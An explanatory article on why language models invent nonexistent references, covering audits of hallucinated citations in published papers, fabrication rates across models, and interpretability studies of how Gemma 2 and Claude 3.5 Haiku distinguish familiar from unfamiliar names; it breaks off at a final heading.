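# How language models come to invent references that do not exist

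## What a fabricated reference is, and how a model writes one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When someone asks it for literature on a subject, it may return a correctly formatted reading list that includes works that do not exist. These entries are called fabricated references, or hallucinated or ghost citations. In 2023, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). By 2025, invented references were appearing in papers that had passed peer review at leading AI conferences.

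One such reference appears in a paper from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It credits Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM: a factorization-machine based neural network for CTR prediction" and gives the venue as the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2015. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list it in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (their company, GPTZero, sells the detector they used). Every part of the reference is real, but the parts come from two different papers. Kingma and Ba published at that conference in 2015, but their paper introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. The title belongs to *DeepFM* (2017), a paper by another group on predicting what users will click.

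### Kinds of error

A reference consists of fields: authors, title, venue, year and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. In the Kingma and Ba case, the fields belong to two different works, which makes it a composite reference, a fabricated reference assembled from parts of several real ones. Other fabricated references are not assembled from real ones. Shmatko and colleagues also list an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a volume, page numbers and a DOI, but neither the article nor the DOI exists. A milder error is to cite a real work but get a field wrong. One NeurIPS paper cites MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who isn't an author and names the wrong conference. Anyone who searches for the title will still find the MuSR paper.

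The line between a damaged real reference and a composite is partly a matter of convention. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably made-up information, so a missing author or venue does not qualify. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, treats errors in two or more fields as the most severe form of fabrication. The largest counts check only whether a work with the cited title exists, so they do not count the Kingma and Ba reference, or any other composite built around a real title, as fabricated.

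Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by hand. Sixty-six had no real counterpart, 27 blended real and invented parts, and 4 had a working identifier that belonged to another paper. Two more contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and the last had a plausible title that matched nothing. Ansari coded alone and gave every reference a primary and a secondary type, which partly explains the headline result that all 100 combined several kinds of error. The shares also reflect the use of GPTZero's tool, which looks for references it cannot verify. Raw model output can look quite different. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini had suggested and a human expert had not. At least 399 led to a real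 paper but had an error in a bibliographic field.

Citing a real source for a claim it does not support is a separate problem. Because the reference is correct, a checker has to read the source, not just find it, to catch the error. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this error more common than invention and harder to detect.

### The 2026 audit

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how many fabricated references reach the scientific record. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, drawn from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a tenth of the recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. Software extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from two large bibliographic databases. It found matches for 95.1%. A language model then discarded entries that were not academic works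 and repaired badly extracted titles. After that, 1.54% still had no match, and a final search in Google Scholar found some of those.

A title that matches no database record may still be real, because databases miss obscure venues and software garbles text. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had people check 2,530 references that software had flagged in conference papers, and 1,301 were valid. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how many references are fabricated overall, without labelling individual ones. Their baseline is the share of unmatched titles in the years before language models were widely used, when it was fairly stable, and they count only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If those trends held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated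 references in 2025.

The figure is a projection, so it can't be precise to six digits. Attributing the excess to language models also rests largely on timing, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the count. The attribution has some support, because the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more of the excess (r = 0.441). The title rule also lowers the count by missing composites like the Kingma and Ba reference, and the team regards its figure as a lower bound.

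A second audit, published in The Lancet, found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits. The difference in methods probably explains much of the gap. The Lancet team verified references that carried a DOI or PubMed number and counted individual cases, so it could miss an invented reference that had no identifier.

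In the arXiv data, names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any known author. Those that did match belonged to people with, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in a comparable sample of real references. This is roughly what we would expect if a model that lacks the right name uses one that was frequent in its training text. The audit cannot show that this is the cause, because it covers only finished papers.

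### Rates in current models

Models produce far more fabricated references than appear in published papers, where authors and reviewers have had a chance to delete them. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them. DeepSeek's model had the lowest share of invalid references, at 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan had the highest, at 94.93%. GPT-5's share was 50.92%.

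Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The models therefore had to rely on parametric memory, which is what a model can reproduce from its weights, the numbers set during training. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of answers gave a title that matched no paper in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

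Fabrication rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, replying that it could not supply reliable details. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Among models that almost always answered, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 13.0%. Even when the paper was real, models often made up the coauthors after giving the right first author.

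In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) report better results for one of the same models. They gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, again without search. Their software verified 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high. This setting controls how much the model reasons before answering. Another 8% to 9% of the references were possible matches. The remaining 12.4% at low effort and 6.8% at high were unresolved, though some may be real works that the databases lack.

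When a model can choose any 20 relevant works, it can stick to famous ones, which models recall far better than rare ones. In the biomedical test, it must instead find one particular work to fill each gap in a passage. A fitting paper may not exist, because 50 of the 69 gaps held a fabricated reference in the published text.

A fabrication rate per reference also does not show how many references a model gives. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba released in 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cite far more, so each answer contains more fabricated references even where the fabricated share has not grown. The paper conjectures that training with search tools rewards a habit of citing, which persists when the tools are removed. This seems plausible but has not been tested.

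Web search lets a model copy a record instead of recalling it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the complete BibTeX entry, with search on. The models invented content in only 1.8% of fields, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. The share of correct fields fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for the most recent ones, which suggests that models rely on memory even when they can search. Because the prompt supplied the title, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model with search invents a whole work.

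Web addresses give a rough idea of how often search-enabled systems fabricate references. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by such systems, mostly from 2025, were not in the Internet Archive and had probably never existed. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the share of ChatGPT's citations that came from its own search results ranged from 88.8% for GPT-4o mini to 100% for GPT-5 Instant. The librarian Aaron Tay reports that research tools almost never fabricate references when they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code.

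Xu and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from search, though they turned it on together with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, which makes the effect of search hard to isolate. None of these studies compares a 2026 model's responses to the same requests with and without search, so it is still unclear how much search helps current models.

### Token by token

Without search, a model cannot look up references, so it writes them using only its weights and the text so far. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which dozens of layers update in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

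Each layer has two main parts. Attention compares the current hidden state with those of earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current state. When the model is about to begin a title, this is how information about the authors' names reaches the position where the title will start. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, and much of what a model retains about particular names seems to sit there. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes:

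h′ = h + attention(h, earlier states)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

After the last layer the model turns the final hidden state into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose the text ends with "Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Ba." and only three tokens could come next, with made-up scores of 5 for "Adam", 3 for "Auto" and 2 for "Deep". Softmax gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The software then picks one, usually but not always the likeliest. If it picks "Deep", the model predicts the next token from text that now includes Kingma, Ba and "Deep". Once the text reaches "DeepFM:", the rest of a much-cited title is close to certain. Ansari describes this as drift, in which later tokens stay consistent with an early mistake. We can't tell from the printed page whether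 the NeurIPS reference came about this way.

The probability of a whole reference is a product in which every field depends on the fields before it:

p(reference) = p(authors) × p(title | authors) × p(venue | authors, title) × …

Every factor also depends on the request. An author list already on the page therefore makes some titles likely and others very unlikely. (In formats that put the title first, the title affects which authors are likely.) Some of the fabricated references found by Shmatko and colleagues fit this pattern. A manuscript on reducing toxic output cites Weijia Xu, Xing Niu and Marine Carpuat, who work on machine translation, for "Controlling toxicity in neural machine translation". The team, year and venue match a real paper, but the title does not. It seems to combine the authors' field with the manuscript's subject. This is indirect evidence at best, since the manuscript's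 subject alone could account for much of the title.

The procedure never checks whether the work exists. Softmax always produces probabilities that add up to one, so there is always a most likely next token. For a pair of unfamiliar authors, the three scores might be 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, which become 39%, 32% and 29%. The software still picks a token, and the finished reference doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

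A model can write a refusal instead of a reference, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for half of its requests. So training can produce something that works like a check, at least before the model writes the first author's name. Only two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined at all often.

A model could also reproduce a fabricated reference that was already in its training text. Ansari proposes this for one NeurIPS reference that also appears in an earlier preprint called NFL-BA, but the preprint appears to be a draft of the same paper, since Shmatko and colleagues list the NeurIPS paper under that name. The 50 biomedical passages that were published with a fabricated reference provide better evidence. The titles that models supplied for these passages bore little resemblance to the fabricated titles in print, with a mean similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test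 is somewhat weakened because some of the published fabrications may be too recent to have been in the models' training text.

### Instruments for looking inside

A finished reference does not show how the model produced it, so researchers record the model's hidden states while it reads or writes, and sometimes alter them. A few methods are common. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

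A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, then adds the results and a learned constant: score = *w* · *h* + *b*. Suppose a probe for whether an author is real uses hidden states of only two numbers, with weights (2, −1) and *b* = 0. The state (3, 1) scores 5, so the probe classifies the name as real, while (1, 4) scores −2, so it classifies the name as invented. If the probe also works on names outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about whether the author is real, or about something correlated with it, such as how common the name is. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

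**AUC** (area under the curve) measures how well such scores separate two groups. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector scores three fabricated references at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three real ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The fabricated reference scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. You can't tell from the AUC alone where to set the alarm threshold, or how many false alarms a user would face when fabricated references are rare.

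A probe needs to know in advance what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features, where a feature is a direction in the hidden state that stands for something recognisable:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each *d* is a direction and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too much activity, so most of the *f* values end up at zero. The state at the end of an unfamiliar surname might be 3.1 times one direction plus 1.2 times another. Researchers label each direction based on the texts that activate it most, perhaps "unknown name" for one and "Slavic surname" for the other. These labels are interpretations and can be wrong.

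**Steering** tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, h + αd, and lets the model continue. If adding the "unknown name" direction at "Jimmy Ba" makes a model decline to name a paper that it otherwise names correctly, the direction influences the answer. A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model's output, so a careful experimenter also tries random directions of the same length.

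**Ablation** means switching a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. An experimenter might ablate one head, which is one of the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. If the probability of "Adam" after Kingma and Ba then drops from 84% to 30%, that head contributed to the recall. If nothing changes, the head may still have contributed, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

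## How Gemma 2 separates names it knows from names it does not

When someone asks for papers by an author who never appeared in a model's training text, the model should say it knows of none. To do that and still answer questions about famous authors, it needs hidden states that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights Google has published. They mostly studied the versions with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B), because Google had also released sparse autoencoders for every layer of both. Their questions were about basketball players, films, cities and songs rather than references, but a reference also consists of facts attached to names.

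### Sorting the names

The names of 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each name had a few facts attached, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a film's director and release date. The researchers turned every fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and let the model complete it. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

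This rule mislabels some names. A model may predict a city's country from the spelling, or have a lot of information about a film but not the facts tested. Ferrando and colleagues accepted this because they only needed two groups that clearly differ. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name, where the model has processed the whole name but not yet begun to answer.

### The separation score

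To find the features that track unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues gave every feature in the sparse autoencoders a separation score:

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f(unknown) is the share of unknown names on which the feature is active, and f(known) is the same share for known names. Suppose a feature is active on 160 of 200 unknown players and on 5 of 100 known ones. Its score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A feature that is active on the same share of both groups scores 0. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that track known names.

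A feature might do well on players and fail on songs, so the team ranked features by their worst score across the four types. For example, a feature that scored 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20 on players, films, cities and songs would rank below one that scored 0.55, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, because 0.20 is lower than 0.45. The team also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, and kept the best "known" feature and the best "unknown" feature for the rest of the study.

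The scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and then level off. The worst-case scores follow the same pattern, so the features that work for all four types are also in the middle layers. This is probably because early attention heads first have to gather the pieces of a name at its last token. Until then, the hidden state at "Jordan" contains little about which Jordan it is. Later heads then fetch facts in much the same way for a player as for a film, so a single signal could serve both. The ranking is designed to favour general features, but it could not have found any if the model had used a separate signal for each type.

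The "unknown" feature activates on "Michael Joordan", the player "Wilson Brown" and the film title "20 Angry Men". The "known" feature activates on the correct versions, and on LeBron James and San Francisco.

### What happens when the features change

Gemma 2 comes in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version, which Google trained further to answer questions and sometimes to admit that it cannot. The autoencoders belong to the base version. The features nonetheless affected the chat version, which Ferrando and colleagues take as a sign that chat training reused a distinction the model already had. (Anthropic later found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names suppress a default refusal.)

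The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to answer 100 questions about unknown names. They searched its answers for stock phrases to count knowledge refusals, in which the model declines because it lacks information, not for safety reasons. When they added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that close the question, the model refused nearly 100% of the questions. Refusals fell sharply when they instead altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along that direction.

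Steering towards "known" had a much smaller effect, lowering refusals only slightly. The evidence that it makes the model invent facts is one example. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, while the steered model made up an answer.

The steering was very strong, with a multiplier α between 400 and 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state it is added to. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model without steering answered "Berlin, Germany". With α at 200, it declined to answer. At 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, although the list contained only basketball players, and at 800 it changed his surname to Barnhart.

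The features also affect how the model recalls facts. In later layers of Gemma 2 2B, some attention heads copy facts from the end of a name to the place where the answer starts. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. With a milder push of α = 100, the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name even when the player was famous, and the "known" feature increased it. If these heads take less from the name, the answer presumably depends more on the rest of the question, such as its being about a basketball player.

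Results in larger models were weaker. Steering changed refusals less in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and in Llama the "known" feature did not lower them at all. To test the attention effect, the team compared each feature with ten random ones. The "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of them in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. (The second-best "unknown" feature in the 9B model beat nine.)

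### Does the model rely on these features?

Changing the hidden state by twice its own size may alter an answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore repeated the experiment in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and then tested the features at values that occur on ordinary questions.

The separation held up on 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside for testing, where the "known" feature had an AUC of 0.87 and the "unknown" feature 0.75. Steering raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. With the original search for stock phrases, the rate after steering would have been 92%, presumably because some replies contain such a phrase but still answer the question.

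On ordinary questions about unknown names, though, the "unknown" feature had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7, while the published steering raises it to about 118. When Che and Li set the feature to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to about 118 at the same token raised refusals by 12 points.

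They also swapped the "unknown" feature's value between questions in 148 matched pairs, where the model refused 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. Copying the value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying it the other way removed 7%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

In one test, the "known" feature did not explain why the model answers more questions correctly when they use a common name instead of a rare one for the same thing. For example, the model does better on questions about "Battlefield Play4Free" than about "BFP4F", which is the same game. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

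So the hidden state at the end of a name contains the information the model needs, but these two features seem to be a small part of it. A broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states of known and unknown names, mattered more. Removing it at the end of the name eliminated 61% of the gap in refusals.

Editing a feature at only one token may also miss much of its role. When Che and Li removed a different direction, linked to refusing on instruction, refusals fell by 6 points if they removed it at one token and by 45 if they removed it everywhere. This may be why Ferrando and colleagues got a large effect when they blocked the "unknown" direction throughout the model. The features are good indicators of an unfamiliar name, but it is doubtful that either one alone normally makes Gemma refuse.

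### A feature that predicts wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when a model did answer a question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers. They read the hidden state at layer 13 just before the answer begins, when the model has processed the whole question and not only the name. They then ranked features by how much their average activity differed between right and wrong answers, relative to the variation within each group.

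The best feature predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732 on test questions. This result excludes questions about players, because the model refused to answer almost all of them. In ordinary text, the feature is active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Some of the wrong answers concern unknown names, so the feature may partly duplicate the familiarity signal.

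Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict whether Gemma 2 2B could recall a particular fact about a name. The probe had an AUC of 0.90 on facts outside its training set. Their standard for recall was lenient: most of the right words had to be among the 500 tokens the model scored highest. A probe could also do fairly well by learning that some kinds of fact, such as a film's genre, are easier to recall than others, whatever the film.

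### What the signal measures

Ferrando and colleagues took both their known and unknown groups from Wikidata, so the "unknown" feature separates real things the model can describe from real things it can't, rather than real things from invented ones.

In a large sample of web text, the team found almost no correlation between the features and the probability of each token (0.07 for "known" and 0.00 for "unknown" in Gemma 2 2B). They checked this because the parts of a famous name predict one another, so the features could have been tracking only how predictable a token is.

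How often a name occurred in the training text is a better candidate, but outsiders usually can't count that. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) could count it in *Toward a Gricean Retreat* because they used Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text. They took real names from Wikidata and had another model invent similar-sounding replacements. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUC above 0.90, and the layers just before the middle again worked best. The models still favored a specific birthplace for an invented person over a vaguer phrase such as "his hometown".

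Their invented names were both unfamiliar and nonexistent, so a probe could have responded to either property. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two by adding real but obscure names. Bielik is a family of Polish models, and the study covers four of them, from 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones that look like normal Polish, then put each name into a short question, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

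Besides a linear probe, the study uses a measure that needs no training: how concentrated the activity in a layer is. Each neuron's share *p* is its squared activation divided by the sum of all the squares, and the concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

C = Σᵢ *pᵢ*²

If one of four neurons accounts for all the activity, C is 1. If all four are equally active, C is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which is high when activity is spread out. The table gives the AUC for athletes, using the better of the two measures at its best layer.

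| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Famous athletes described correctly in all 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 |

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes any score look better. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and invented names, the best layer's score still passed about 0.70 in one shuffle out of 20. The scores for separating famous names from either obscure or invented ones are well above that level, as are those for separating famous from invented cities, writers and musicians. In the 1.5B model, the score for separating obscure from invented athletes is not clearly above it.

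The larger models represent obscure and invented names similarly but not identically, and a probe trained to tell them apart had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91. The difference could come from unusual letter sequences in the invented names or from rare mentions of the obscure athletes in the training text.

The four Bielik models almost never acted on the signal, refusing only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but with the same request, Google's newer Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

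Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for a reason in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They found that a direction that detects invented names lay about 83 degrees from the direction that produces refusals, so moving the model's internal state along one barely moves it along the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small Llama model had a similar angle and refused every invented name.

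### Familiarity, knowledge and existence

The word "known" can refer to three properties. A name is familiar if the model's hidden states indicate that it occurred often in training. The model knows a fact if it can produce that fact from memory stored in its parameters. The third property is whether the named thing exists, which cannot be determined from the model alone.

Models often recognize a name without knowing the facts about it. Bielik 1.5B separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet it described none of the famous ones correctly in all five attempts. The grading was strict and sometimes failed answers that a length limit had cut off, but even under a milder standard, only 6 of 42 athletes passed. In Tamoyan and colleagues' data, Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 names.

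*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests why. A thing's prominence correlates with whether models recognize its name, but much less with whether they know its founding year, perhaps because each fact has to appear often enough on its own. Models gave wrong founding years in up to 47% of cases and wrong capitals in fewer than 1%. Any four-digit number in the right range looks plausible as a founding year, and the same is true of the year in a reference.

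A model can also be familiar with something that does not exist, such as Sherlock Holmes, who appears often in its training data. For this reason, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates statements about characters in well-known fiction from statements about newly made-up things.

The name of a real author with three rarely cited papers may occur only a handful of times in the training text, so its hidden state will probably resemble that of an invented name. A system that declined to answer whenever a name was unfamiliar would decline here too. That may be the right outcome, because the model is unlikely to recall the titles, and Brzezinka recommends sending such questions to a search tool. But it would be wrong to conclude from a refusal that the author does not exist, since Gemma 4 12B refused slightly more often for obscure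 athletes than for invented ones.

An invented title made of familiar words is harder to judge. For example, a manuscript credited three real researchers with a nonexistent paper called "Controlling toxicity in neural machine translation", and every phrase in that title is common in the field. A useful signal would have to respond to the whole title rather than its individual words. The "unknown" feature can do this, since it is active on "Turquoise Submarine", but that is a single example and a small change to a very famous title.

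Ferrando and colleagues ran a larger test that comes closer, using 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. It missed nearly half of the titles in the two Gemma models, although older songs may share some of those titles.

Gemma 2 2B is similarly weak at refusing questions about plausible invented names. Galeone and colleagues found that it declined only 13% of questions about names like the Treaty of Valmora, compared with 40% for obviously invented names like the country of Karvistan. Their probe separated invented from real names perfectly, but every invented name in that test set was obviously fake. None of these experiments used paper titles, so how well the signal works on them is unknown.

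Even a perfect familiarity signal would not flag a composite reference that credits *DeepFM* to Kingma and Ba, because the names are familiar and the title is much cited. The error is in the pairing of authors and title, which a feature that responds to one name at a time does not detect. Composites of this kind may be common, since the 2026 audit found that the recognisable names in fabricated references tend to belong to people who publish a lot.

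## Why Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, and it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced both answers through the model's features to find out why it named a paper for Karpathy but not for Batson.

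### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder of the kind used on Gemma 2 describes the hidden state at one layer, but it doesn't show how features in that layer affect features in later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features takes the hidden state at one layer as input and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training again penalises having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one token.

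The researchers replace the model's feed-forward parts with these features, which gives an imperfect copy called a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time in a test that left out easy tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the replacement gets wrong as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the replacement may still compute it differently.

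An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt to one output token. The connection from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it raises or lowers the target's input. A negative weight means that the source inhibits the target. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming connections, and it becomes active only if that sum passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential features, about nine in ten, which costs about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

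One graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* covers a prompt that cites an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and stops after the first digit of the year. Haiku continued with "995" at a probability of 98.6%, and the graph suggests that it reached this year by addition (1959 + 36 = 1995). Features for journals founded around 1960 combined with features for the volume number. The final 5 came from a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which also helps with ordinary sums. When the researchers suppressed that feature, 1997 became the most likely year. When they replaced it with one for adding 9 and 9, the model gave 1998. A model that works out years like this could presumably produce a believable one for an article that does not exist.

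The method copies the attention weights from the original model without explaining them. A graph can show that information about a name reached the place where the answer starts, but not why attention moved it there. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### A refusal that is on by default

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is a made-up name, but a sport is the obvious way to finish the sentence. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Chat training seems to have added something that stops the guess.

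In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sports push towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards declining. The "can't answer" group gets direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the refusal is on by default. A second group, "unknown name", strengthens it. This group also appears to be on by default, since a general feature for first names helps to activate it. Its label is partly a guess, because the features are active on surnames in general and the researchers named them for their role in the graph.

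The graph for Michael Jordan contains a third group, "known answer", whose features resemble the "known" feature in Gemma 2. Features specific to Jordan activate this group, and both sets of features inhibit the refusal. The model then answers "Basketball" with 99.9% probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 2. For Batkin, it might receive 5 from the chat features, 3 from "unknown name" and −1 from "known answer", a total of 7, so it becomes active. For Jordan, it might receive 5, 0 and −6 from the same sources, a total of −1, so it stays inactive.

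To check this account, the researchers changed the activity of one group at a time in Haiku itself. The multiples below are relative to the group's ordinary activity, and a reply counts as a refusal if it starts with "I", as in "I apologize".

| Question about | Change | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
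| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | Chess 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Playoffs", 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the last one doesn't. Activating the "unknown name" features never made the model refuse the Jordan question, at any strength that didn't break the model. The "can't answer" group barely changed, perhaps because the features for Jordan kept inhibiting it. Galeone and colleagues got a similar result in Gemma 2 2B with a feature that is active on 88% of invented names and on no real ones. Amplifying it even to 50 times its normal strength did not change the model's refusals.

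The interventions also push features far outside their natural range. These features are always zero or positive, so a setting of −20× never occurs in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues see the need for such strong interventions as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results give reason to take that seriously, since Gemma's "unknown" feature had a large effect under strong steering and almost none at natural values.

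### Batson and Karpathy

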